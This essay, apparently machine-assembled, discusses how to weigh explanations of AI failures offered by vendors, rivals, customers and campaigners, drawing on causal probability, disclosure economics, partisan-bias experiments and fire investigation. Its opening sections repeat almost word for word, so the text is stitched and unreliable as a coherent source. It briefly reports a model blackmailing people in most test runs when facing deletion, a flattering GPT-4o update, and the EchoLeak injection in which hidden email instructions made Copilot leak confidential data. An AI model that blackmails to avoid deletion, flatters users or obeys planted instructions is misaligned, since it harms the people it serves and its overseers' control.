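# How to judge explanations of AI failures that come from interested parties

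## Who explains an AI failure, and what the explanation must show

When an AI system fails, people start explaining why long before anyone has investigated. The company that sold the system usually speaks early, as do its competitors, customers who lost money or data, their lawyers, and groups that campaign about the technology. Most of them know something useful, but most also stand to gain or lose depending on which explanation is accepted. How far to trust such explanations is an old question in law, medicine and accident investigation. Research on investigating AI systems, under names such as AI forensics, incident analysis and failure attribution, is much newer, and much of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

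In an invented case, a small online retailer uses a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software commands on its own, to tidy up its code. One night the agent runs a command that deletes the live database of customer orders. Nobody disputes that the retailer had given the agent full administrator rights, or that the vendor had shipped a new version of the model the day before.

The vendor would like to blame the administrator rights, because that makes the loss a user error rather than a fault in the product. A rival that sells a more restricted agent would prefer to blame a lack of basic safeguards in the vendor's product. The retailer wants compensation and points to the new model version. A campaigner who thinks AI companies are building systems they cannot control prefers an account in which the agent knew the deletion was forbidden and went ahead. The retailer's insurer may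 also favour one explanation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market with contributors from insurers and AI companies, advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses that arise from failures at the companies supplying the underlying models. An insurer with that clause might pay if the retailer's settings caused the loss and refuse if the model did.

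Each of these explanations is a post-hoc causal claim, a statement made after a failure about what caused it. Each speaker is an interested party, meaning anyone who could gain or lose money, reputation or support for a cause, or face liability, depending on which explanation others accept. An interested party may still be right, may be the only one who has seen the evidence, and may sincerely believe what it says, since taking a side tends to shift people's judgement.

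Several of these explanations are compatible as claims about cause. The agent could not have deleted the database with narrower rights, and it might not have tried with the old model version. The parties disagree more sharply about blame, meaning who should have acted differently, which depends on contracts, warnings and what each side could reasonably expect. The administrator rights helped cause the loss whether or not the vendor had told customers to grant them, but granting them was a fault only if the retailer had reason to know better. The phrase "user error" appeals to vendors partly because it does not separate cause from blame.

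### When a factor counts as a cause

General causation concerns whether a factor can produce this kind of failure, and specific causation concerns whether it did so in this instance. The retailer could prove, over thousands of test runs, that the new model version deletes data more often than the old one without proving that the new version caused the loss of its database, because the old version sometimes deleted data too.

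For the single case, the usual definition of a cause is counterfactual: without the factor, and with everything else the same, the failure would not have happened. A counterfactual test tries this out by changing one suspected cause while holding the rest fixed. Often nobody can know the answer for certain, and then it becomes a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, define the probability of necessity as the chance that the failure would not have occurred without the factor, given that the factor was present and the failure did occur. Under one condition, to which I will not give a name yet but which rules out hidden common causes, they derive a floor for it:

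## Who explains an AI failure, and what the explanation must show

When an AI system fails, people start explaining the failure long before anyone has investigated it. The company that sold the system usually speaks early, and so do its competitors, the customers who lost money or data, their lawyers, and groups that campaign about the technology. Most of them know something useful, but most also stand to gain or lose by the answer. People in law, medicine and accident investigation have long asked how far to trust such explanations, but research on investigating AI systems is much newer. It goes by names such as AI forensics, incident analysis and failure attribution, and much of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

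Suppose a small online retailer uses a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software commands on its own, to tidy up its code. One night the agent runs a command that deletes the live database of customer orders. Nobody disputes that the retailer had given the agent full administrator rights, or that the vendor had shipped a new version of the model the day before.

The vendor would prefer to blame the administrator rights, because that makes the loss a user error rather than a fault in the product. A rival that sells a more restricted agent would prefer to blame a lack of basic safeguards in the vendor's product. The retailer wants compensation and points to the new model version. A campaigner who thinks AI companies are building systems they cannot control prefers an account in which the agent knew the deletion was forbidden and went ahead. The retailer's insurer may also have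 a preference. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market with contributors from insurers and AI companies, advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies supplying the underlying models. An insurer with that exclusion might pay if the retailer's settings caused the loss and refuse if the model did.

Each of these explanations is a post-hoc causal claim, meaning a statement made after a failure about what caused it. Each speaker is an interested party, meaning a person or organization whose finances, reputation, liability or cause is affected by which explanation others accept. An interested party may still be right, and may be the only one who has seen the evidence. It may also sincerely believe what it says, since taking a side tends to shift people's judgement.

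Several of these explanations are compatible as accounts of what caused the loss. The agent could not have deleted the database with narrower rights, and it might not have tried with the old model version. The parties disagree more sharply over blame, meaning who should have acted differently, and that depends on contracts, warnings and what each side could reasonably expect. The administrator rights helped cause the loss whether or not the vendor had told customers to grant them, but granting them was the retailer's fault only if it had reason to know better. Vendors like the phrase "user error" partly because it blurs the difference between cause and blame.

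### When a factor counts as a cause

General causation concerns whether a factor can produce this kind of failure, and specific causation concerns whether it did so in this instance. Even if the retailer proved, over thousands of test runs, that the new model version deletes data more often than the old one, it would not have proved that the new version caused the loss of its database, because the old version sometimes deleted data too.

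For the single case, the usual definition of a cause is counterfactual: without the factor, and with everything else the same, the failure would not have happened. A counterfactual test tries this out by changing one suspected cause while holding the rest fixed. Often nobody can know the answer for certain, and then it becomes a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the chance that the failure would not have occurred without the factor, given that the factor was present and the failure did occur. If no hidden third influence distorts the comparison, PN has a floor:

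PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

Here RR, the relative risk, is the failure rate with the factor divided by the failure rate without it. Suppose the new version deletes a live database in 30 of every 10,000 sessions and the old version in 10 of every 10,000. RR is 3, and the floor is 1 − 1/3, or about 67%. If the same 10,000 sessions had used the old version, 10 would have failed. So at most 10 of the 30 failures would have happened anyway, and at least 20 would not have happened without the new version.

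The 67% figure is a minimum because the new version might also prevent some failures. If it prevented 5 of the 10 failures that would have occurred under the old version, only 5 of the 30 failures would have happened anyway, and PN would be 25 in 30, or 83%. If the new version never prevents a failure, PN is exactly 67%. Courts have often treated an RR above 2 as the threshold for legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl call this a conservative reading of "more probable than not", because PN must exceed one half when RR exceeds 2 but may also exceed it when RR is lower.

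Statisticians call this hidden third influence confounding, and it is common in usage data. Customers who switch early to a new version may also give their agents the riskiest jobs. Suppose the sessions using the new version would have failed 20 times in 10,000 even with the old one. Then 20 of the 30 failures would have happened anyway (again supposing that the new version prevents none), and PN drops from 67% to 33%, although the raw failure rates have not changed. Assigning versions to tasks at random removes the problem. A vendor can do that fairly easily, but a customer usually cannot.

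Counting sessions that "would have failed anyway" assumes that each session has a fixed outcome under each version, but language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same session can end differently on a second run. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) reworks the theory for systems that are random by nature. For these systems, "never prevents" is too strict, because it would mean that in any given hidden circumstances, either the new version always fails or the old one never does. The paper instead assumes only that the factor never lowers the chance of failure, which makes 1 − 1/RR a lower bound again. With the figures above, PN could then lie anywhere from 67% to almost 100%.

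The top of that range is weaker evidence against the factor than it seems. Watson and Beckers show that, with no hidden influences, PN is just the chance that a session without the factor goes well, which is 99.9% here. But a factor that made no difference would also get 99.9% if the failure rate were one in a thousand with or without it, because such a rare accident almost never repeats on a fresh run. So a vendor that re-runs the retailer's session with narrower rights and reports that the agent left the database alone has shown almost nothing. It also has to re-run the session many times with the rights unchanged and compare the results.

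### What an interested statement is worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the earlier odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a vendor would announce "user error" 95% of the time when that is true and 80% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so a listener who started at even odds should now put the probability of user error at about 54%. The listener has learned very little, because the vendor would probably have made the same announcement even if it were false.

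Now the vendor publishes the full log of the session, in which an employee of the retailer approves the deletion after a clear warning. A vendor with a true story could produce such a log, say, 95% of the time again. A vendor with a false one could match it through luck, selective cutting or forgery perhaps 10% of the time. The ratio is 9.5, which raises a 50% probability that the vendor's story is true to about 90%. These percentages are guesses, and people will argue over them, but they focus the argument on how hard the evidence would be to produce if the story were false. Adding technical detail does not by itself raise the ratio. A log that proves beyond doubt that the retailer granted administrator rights has a ratio of 1 between the retailer's explanation and the vendor's, because the rights were in place under both.

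Admissions against interest carry more weight for the same reason. A vendor might blame its new model version 15% of the time when that version was at fault, and perhaps 1% of the time when it was not. The admission is then 15 times as likely if the version was at fault, which raises a listener's probability of fault from 50% to about 94%. An admission deserves less weight when it is convenient for the vendor. A vendor that admits to a faulty setting, fixed the same afternoon, may be diverting attention from a fault in the model that would take months to fix. The listener should then ask how often the vendor would admit to the small fault if the large one were the real cause.

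### Why AI failures are hard to reconstruct

The evidence about an AI agent's failure is often poor, even though the agent works through software and somebody could in principle record everything it does. Unlike a conventional program, which tends to stop with an error message where it breaks, an agent can carry on without any sign of trouble, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The effects of an early bad decision may surface only many steps later.

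An AI failure can also have several causes that combine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system factors (training data, standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent meets) and cognitive errors (observable slips such as overlooking an input, with no claim about a humanlike mind). One of its examples is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. In a case like that, parties can name different causes and all be partly right.

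Most published explanations of agent failures are produced by a person or another AI model reading the transcript, the stored record of the model's inputs, written reasoning and actions during a run, and picking out what went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a reader cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. In their work on a collection of 24,000 recorded runs, 84.9% of the successful attacks on agents came through the responses of online services. But the attack also came by that route in 84.6% of the test tasks they had labelled, so the first figure does not show a weakness in how agents treat such services. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which gives no ground for blaming one route over the other.

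The campaigner's explanation is even harder to confirm from a transcript, because it concerns why the model acted. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the premise that confusion alone can produce an alarming action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on "model forensics", lists ten alarming behaviours for which investigators later found benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of test runs in which it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. At least three of the ten explanations come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so a sceptic may trust them less, as with other vendor explanations. The experiments deserve more weight than the interpretations because other researchers can repeat the experiments.

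Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose running the counterfactual by restoring the system to a point midway through the run, changing only the suspected piece of its history, and letting the agent continue. Restoring the system exactly is difficult. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then had a fixed script, with no AI model, continue from each. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random-number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. A vendor could therefore replay an incident five times in good faith and get the same result each time without reproducing what originally happened.

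When investigators can't replay a failure exactly, they can resample by re-running the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript, often with the evidence edited, to see how often its behaviour changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that resamples one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It has so far been tested on synthetic cases with known answers. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) add a placebo comparison, which is needed when failures are rare. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substitute a corrected action proposed by a diagnosing model, and let the agent finish five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action as the placebo, and subtract its success rate from that of the corrected action. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 diagnosing models scored 51 percentage points above the placebo,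 and 5 of the failures could not be repaired by any of the models.

This is a better test than checking whether an explanation matches a human reader's choice of the "decisive step", since a run may have several points at which somebody could have saved it. But Canale and Soulis kept only failures that mostly recurred on a restart, so their results do not cover a freak accident like the retailer's. A correction can also work without identifying what started the trouble. For example, narrower rights would have saved the database whatever led the agent to attempt the deletion.

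### What each level of access allows

All these tests require records. One party usually holds most of them, and they may not last. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or longer if it detected a breach of its usage policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. A provider can also update or retire the model before an investigation begins.

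Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that an investigator's access limits what they can conclude. White-box (full) access, which the model's owner normally has, covers the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and everything around it. Grey-box (partial) access, typical of a business that uses someone else's model, covers the logs, instructions, stored documents and records of actions, but not the model. Black-box (outside-only) access, which a regulator usually has, covers only what goes in and what comes out.

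Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advice firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider has full access and traces the steering to poisoned examples in the data it used for the last stage of training. The firm cannot look inside the model, but it can replay the parts of the system it controls. It shows that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that its policy checks ran as configured. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully in a systematic way, but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what the model was reading. The provider has also changed the model by the time the regulator examines it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade confidence in the provider's conclusion as high, the firm's as medium and the regulator's as low.

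Those grades describe what each investigator is entitled to conclude, not what everyone else should believe. In the story, the provider's finding is easy to accept because it counts against the provider. If the provider had cleared its own training data and blamed the firm's documents, the regulator would have had the same weak evidence plus a statement like the 54% one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a related problem: the people a failure hits first are often the furthest from the evidence that best explains it, such as weights and training data. Outsiders can still help establish general causation by running the system with and without a suspected input and counting failures, provided that it is still the same system. To explain the single incident, they also need the transcript.

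Even full access to a model does not settle every question about a failure. Methods that trace a behaviour back to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), which examines models' internal workings, concludes that clean counterfactuals are rarely possible in realistic agent runs because no two runs are similar enough to compare part by part.

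EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, illustrates the limits of public information about AI failures. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data. From the public notices, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the surrounding software had failed to filter the email and the output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Without knowing that, they could not judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate. They say an outside investigator, employed by none of the parties, would need detailed activity logs, the model's reasoning traces, and documentation of the defences before and after the repair. Developers hold this material and, as Ezell and colleagues note, have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

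Regulation so far relies on the interested party's own account. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forms. The EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, gives providers of high-risk systems between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The European Commission's template has open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definite root cause to a final report. The framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at least makes the reporter say whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may yield uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. Many events also fall outside the duty to report. If the retailer restored its database from a backup within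 the hour, the EU's definition of a serious incident would probably not cover the event, though the public AI Incident Database, which accepts near misses, could list it.

Insurers may have more leverage than the forms provide. Trout and colleagues want them to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. This would give the retailer a reason to preserve its logs and press the vendor for the rest.

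## How an interest in the answer changes what people conclude

An insurer that asks the vendor for a forensic report is relying on an interested party, and so is a regulator that reads the vendor's incident form. Economists have described conditions under which, in theory, a listener gets the whole truth from people who would rather hide it. The standard account is *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985). Most of those conditions don't hold in disputes about AI failures. Experiments also suggest that people who take a side tend to start believing it, which the theory doesn't account for.

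### Why silence can give a party away

In the model, a party may withhold evidence but cannot lie, because others can check whatever it presents. The listener knows which way the party wants the decision to go and that the party has the evidence.

Suppose the vendor's log establishes what share of the retailer's loss the vendor ought to bear, and that the share is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. An insurer charges the vendor its best estimate of that share. If no vendor ever showed its log, the insurer would charge 50%, so a vendor whose share is 0 or 25% would save money by showing its log. Once those vendors do so, a silent vendor's share must be 50, 75 or 100%, and the insurer charges silent vendors the average, which is 75%. The 50% vendor now saves money by showing its log too. The charge for silent vendors then rises to 87.5%, so the 75% vendor also shows its log. Only a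 vendor whose share is 100% has nothing to gain by showing its log, so the insurer can infer that share from the vendor's silence.

Economists call this process unravelling. It also defeats half-truths. If a vendor truthfully states that its share is "at most 75%", a sceptical insurer charges 75%, because it reasons that a vendor with better news would have given it. This works without an opponent or investigator, but in Milgrom and Roberts the result depends on a listener who knows what to ask about and how someone with something to hide would behave.

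An insurer that believes what it sees and reads nothing into silence would do badly if it heard only from the vendor, but competition can protect it. Suppose the retailer has the same log and wants the vendor's share to be as high as possible. The retailer will produce the log if the insurer is about to charge the vendor too little, and the vendor will produce it if the insurer is about to charge too much. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica give the general condition for this protection, which is that some party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

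That requires more than two parties who are angry with each other. If the same session had also exposed customers' personal data, the vendor and the retailer might both prefer that nobody investigate, and their dispute over the bill would not reveal the exposure. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when interests are not opposed enough, the listener needs both competition and scepticism.

### Where the reasoning breaks down

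The model's guarantee covers only evidence that others can check, such as a log, and not a bare announcement of "user error". When a party always wants to push belief in the same direction and nobody can verify what it says, a rational listener should ignore its words completely. The vendor's bare announcement in the earlier example was nearly that uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.19. Competition fails for a related reason when only one side holds the records. The retailer can complain that the insurer got the share wrong, but it has no log to support the complaint.

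Silence also loses much of its meaning if the vendor might honestly have no log, for instance because the customer chose to have nothing stored. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, use a version of this idea from the economist Ronald Dye. Let p be the probability that the vendor has the log, and h the proportion of possible logs that it would hide. The insurer's estimate after silence is then a weighted average:

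estimate = [(1 − p) × average of all logs + p × h × average of hidden logs] / [(1 − p) + p × h]

With p at one half, vendors that are 0, 25 or 50% at fault still show their logs, and those at 75 and 100% hide them. So h is 2/5, the vendors hiding logs are 87.5% at fault on average, and the estimate after silence is about 61%. Every silent vendor then pays 61%, although the one wholly at fault would pay 100% if the truth were known, and those that really have no log would pay 50% on average. If p rises to 0.9, the 75% vendor also shows its log, and the estimate after silence rises to about 82%. A duty to keep logs would therefore do some good even before anyone reads them, because it makes a missing log more suspicious.

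Kartik and colleagues focus mainly on cases where disclosure has a cost, such as lawyers' time or the loss of a trade secret. In these cases, adding a second party can leave the listener worse off, even if the two parties want opposite things. A vendor with middling evidence may decide that showing it isn't worth the expense, even though the insurer will then judge the vendor more harshly than the evidence deserves. If the retailer is also going to produce evidence, the vendor expects that evidence, on average, to move the insurer's estimate towards what the vendor knows to be true. Silence then hurts the vendor less, so it discloses less. The insurer can lose more from this than it gains from the retailer's evidence.

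Penalties for hiding evidence reverse the effect. A vendor that conceals bad news and risks a fine hopes the insurer will think better of it than it deserves, and another party's evidence tends to make that less likely. An additional party then always helps the listener. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. For AI failures, this suggests that inviting rival explanations works best alongside a real penalty for withholding logs. Without one, a public contest between explanations may produce less evidence than it appears to.

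Real listeners are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player held private information and could reveal it or stay silent. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players underestimated how bad the withheld news was unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Someone reading a company's account of an AI failure rarely gets such feedback, because the true cause may never come out.

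### Reading the same file from different sides

The parties discussed so far knew the truth and chose what to show. In the 1990s, economists, psychologists and lawyers tested whether taking a side changes what people think the truth is. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver of a car. One participant played the motorcyclist and another the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew the other had read them. Each then guessed what a judge had awarded on the same papers, with a bonus for coming within $5,000, and named a settlement that would seem fair to a neutral person. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in pretend legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. The judge had awarded $30,560.

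Half of the pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and the other half only after they had read it and written down their guesses. Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, against 6% of the others. Autor (2006), in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. Roles were assigned at random, so the difference cannot come from motorcyclists and drivers being different sorts of people. Bluffing is also a poor explanation, since both groups had the same reasons to bluff once the bargaining began. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a laboratory replication of the bias.

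In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) then tested a way to reduce the bias. They gave the same case to 98 business students, who knew their side from the start, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Without the list, the two sides' guesses about the judge's award differed by about $21,800 on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. With it, the guesses differed by about $4,700 and only 4% failed. The instruction also warned students that people in disputes often overlook their weaknesses, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Still, a warning alone does not seem to be enough. In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias changed neither their guesses nor their chances of settling. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

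An older experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe shows how this can happen even when everyone's view is reasonable. The psychologists Messick and Sentis told people that one worker had earned $25 for 7 hours and asked what a second worker should get for 10 hours. People who imagined themselves as the second worker said $35.24 on average, while people who imagined themselves as the first said $30.29. Equal pay per hour would give $35.71, and equal pay per person would give $25. Both rules are defensible, and people leaned towards the one that favoured them. In the dispute over the retailer's database, one person can likewise sincerely ask what was unusual about that night and point to the new model version, while another asks what a careful customer would have done and answers that they would have restricted the rights.

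Prior suspicion can also change the evidence. Autor's notes describe a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, in which students questioned suspects about a staged theft. The researchers told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that only 20% were. Outside observers, who heard only recordings, judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt and 30% when the interrogator had not. That difference could be chance (p < 0.08). The interrogators also reported pressing hardest on suspects who were innocent. Something similar might happen when a person who already suspects an AI model of deceit questions it about an incident, though a model may not react to pressure as a student does.

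### Experts who work for one side

An interest in the answer can sway professionals as well as students. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All the experts scored the offenders on two widely used risk-assessment instruments, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

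The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores on each side follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, against 50% if the side made no difference. Other comparisons showed smaller effects. The effect was stronger on a psychopathy checklist, which leaves more to the scorer's judgement, than on an instrument that mostly counts facts about the offender's record.

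The researchers call experts' tendency to reach conclusions that favour the side that retained them adversarial allegiance. They needed the deception because real cases cannot isolate this effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that lawyers deliberately look for experts who will support them, so a partisan report may come from an expert who was already partisan or from a neutral one who became partisan after being hired. After the study, the researchers sent the experts their scores so that each could see how they compared. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that this did little to change the experts' view of themselves. The forensic psychologist Randy Otto described the usual attitude as "it's not a problem for me".

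Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in American jurisdictions with the death penalty whose requests they would accept in capital cases. About 68% would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers mean more support for the death penalty, the defence-only group averaged 2.0, those who would refuse everyone 2.7, and those who would work for any side 3.3. These are stated intentions rather than actual cases, and the defence-only group had just 18 people. But they suggest that the pool of willing experts can be lopsided even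 when each expert is sincere and unaffected by the fee. I expect the same among people who study AI, some of whom prefer to work for developers and others for their critics, though Neal's survey is not evidence about them.

Later results have been less consistent. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous case file about alleged child abuse, along with a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Who sent the letter made no statistically significant difference to how credible they rated the allegation, but it did affect which evidence they found most compelling. On a scale from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the accuser), people working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than people working for the accuser's side. The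 p-value was 0.047, only just under the usual threshold, so the finding is fragile. Two earlier sets of experiments, which both used the same materials, had produced conflicting results on whether such letters create allegiance at all.

Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants used a method from intelligence analysis, in which one lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or choice of evidence, though it seems well suited to investigating an AI failure. Nobody knows why listing weaknesses worked so well for the business students when more elaborate methods have mostly failed with experts. Perhaps it was because the students were guessing a judge's award and had a reason to get it right, whereas the German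 case had no correct answer. A vendor's report that compares five hypotheses in a table may be no less partisan than one that doesn't.

### When the interested party pays for the research

Medicine has the most evidence on how funding affects results. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated their review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical studies. The review covers 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Studies funded by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also matched their own results less often.

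The reviewers could not explain this pattern by poor methods. Company-funded studies did about as well as the rest on the usual checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But those checks miss a good deal. A company can run each published trial well and still compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, measure the outcome on which its drug does best, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

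Some of the difference is probably innocent, because companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. But that cannot explain the results in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, a 2006 paper by Stephan Heres and colleagues. In company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of cases, though the drugs cannot all be better than one another.

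The evidence for AI is thinner and consists mostly of single comparisons. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and found that the model solved about 10%. Epoch AI suggested several reasons for the gap that involve no dishonesty. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better surrounding software, and the two tests used different sets of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Epoch AI was not fully independent, since OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

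*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported a mechanism closer to the unpublished drug trial. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only through measurement error, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average, even if every test was honest. A vendor could do the same after a failure by re-running the incident under many settings and publishing the run that clears its model, in which case the number of runs it tried matters as much as the result.

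### Telling people about the conflict

The usual remedy is to make people declare their interests. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it up close. The researchers paid some advisers when the participant's guess was accurate and others when it was high. They told only some of the participants whose advisers were paid for high guesses about that incentive.

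Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with a reason to push the guess up suggested about $20 when the guesser did not know about this incentive and about $24 when the guesser did, so disclosure made the advice worse. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the suspicion they expected, or have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. The guessers discounted the advice, but by too little. Their average guess rose from about $17 without disclosure to about $18 with it, and the advisers earned more.

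The participants were strangers guessing at coins in one short session, with no reputation to protect. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, or when people could decide in private. In 2014 Sah and Loewenstein found that having to disclose a conflict led more advisers to avoid it when they could.

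A declaration of interest adds little to an AI vendor's account of its own failure, since everyone knows who sells the product. It matters more for an academic or a consultant whose funding is not obvious. Even then, readers have to guess how much to discount the account, and the people guessing at the coins got that wrong.

### Is it a fallacy to bring up motive?

Logic textbooks treat it as a fallacy to reject a claim because of who makes it, and a company's defenders often make this objection when critics point to its interests. The objection is sound for any claim the critics can check themselves. If the company publishes the complete log and the means to re-run the session, its motives don't affect the result when a critic re-runs it.

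The listener also has to take something on trust with most post-hoc causal claims. The vendor may have shown every relevant part of the log or only the parts that suit it, and it may have run its test once or forty times. Motive matters here, but an interest in the answer usually pushes the likelihood ratio of a statement towards 1, not past it. To count the statement as evidence for the opposite, the listener would have to think the vendor was more likely to make it if it were false than if it were true, which is seldom reasonable.

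Suppose 50 of every 100 independent trials find that a product works. At 1.27 times that rate, the Cochrane figure, about 64 of every 100 company-funded trials would find the same. If the two groups tested equally good products, roughly 50 of those 64 would have been favourable without the company's money. A reader who rejected all 64 would then be wrong about roughly 50 of them, while a reader who believed all 64 would be wrong about roughly 14 and would not know which.

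The objection is stronger in practice. Everyone in the dispute over the retailer's database has a motive, including the campaigner and the rival, and people tend to notice only the other side's, as did the participants who were warned about self-serving bias. People can easily use talk about motives to avoid the evidence, and a listener who examines one party's motives should examine the others' too.

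The experiments also suggest a safeguard that doesn't require accusing anyone of bias. People settled far more often when they read the Texas file before learning which side they were on, so an expert examining an AI failure could read the log and write down a first opinion before finding out who is paying. This would take some care, because a log full of one company's product names often reveals the client.

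## Fire investigation: how unsound findings of cause were exposed

Fire investigation is probably the forensic field closest to explaining an AI failure. Most forensic experts compare things, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene with one from a suspect, but a fire investigator has to work backwards from a burned building to whatever started the fire. The fire has destroyed some of the evidence, and quite different causes can leave similar damage. For decades, American investigators distinguished arson from accident by signs they had learned from older colleagues. Researchers then began setting test fires, whose causes they knew, and found that many of the signs could not be used to tell the two apart.

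### The Willingham case

On December 23, 1991, a house fire in Corsicana, Texas, killed the three children of Cameron Todd Willingham. A jury convicted him of setting it, and Texas executed him in February 2004. The main expert witness was Manuel Vasquez, a deputy state fire marshal, who told the jury, "The fire tells a story. I am just the interpreter." He thought someone had poured an accelerant, a liquid fuel that helps a fire spread.

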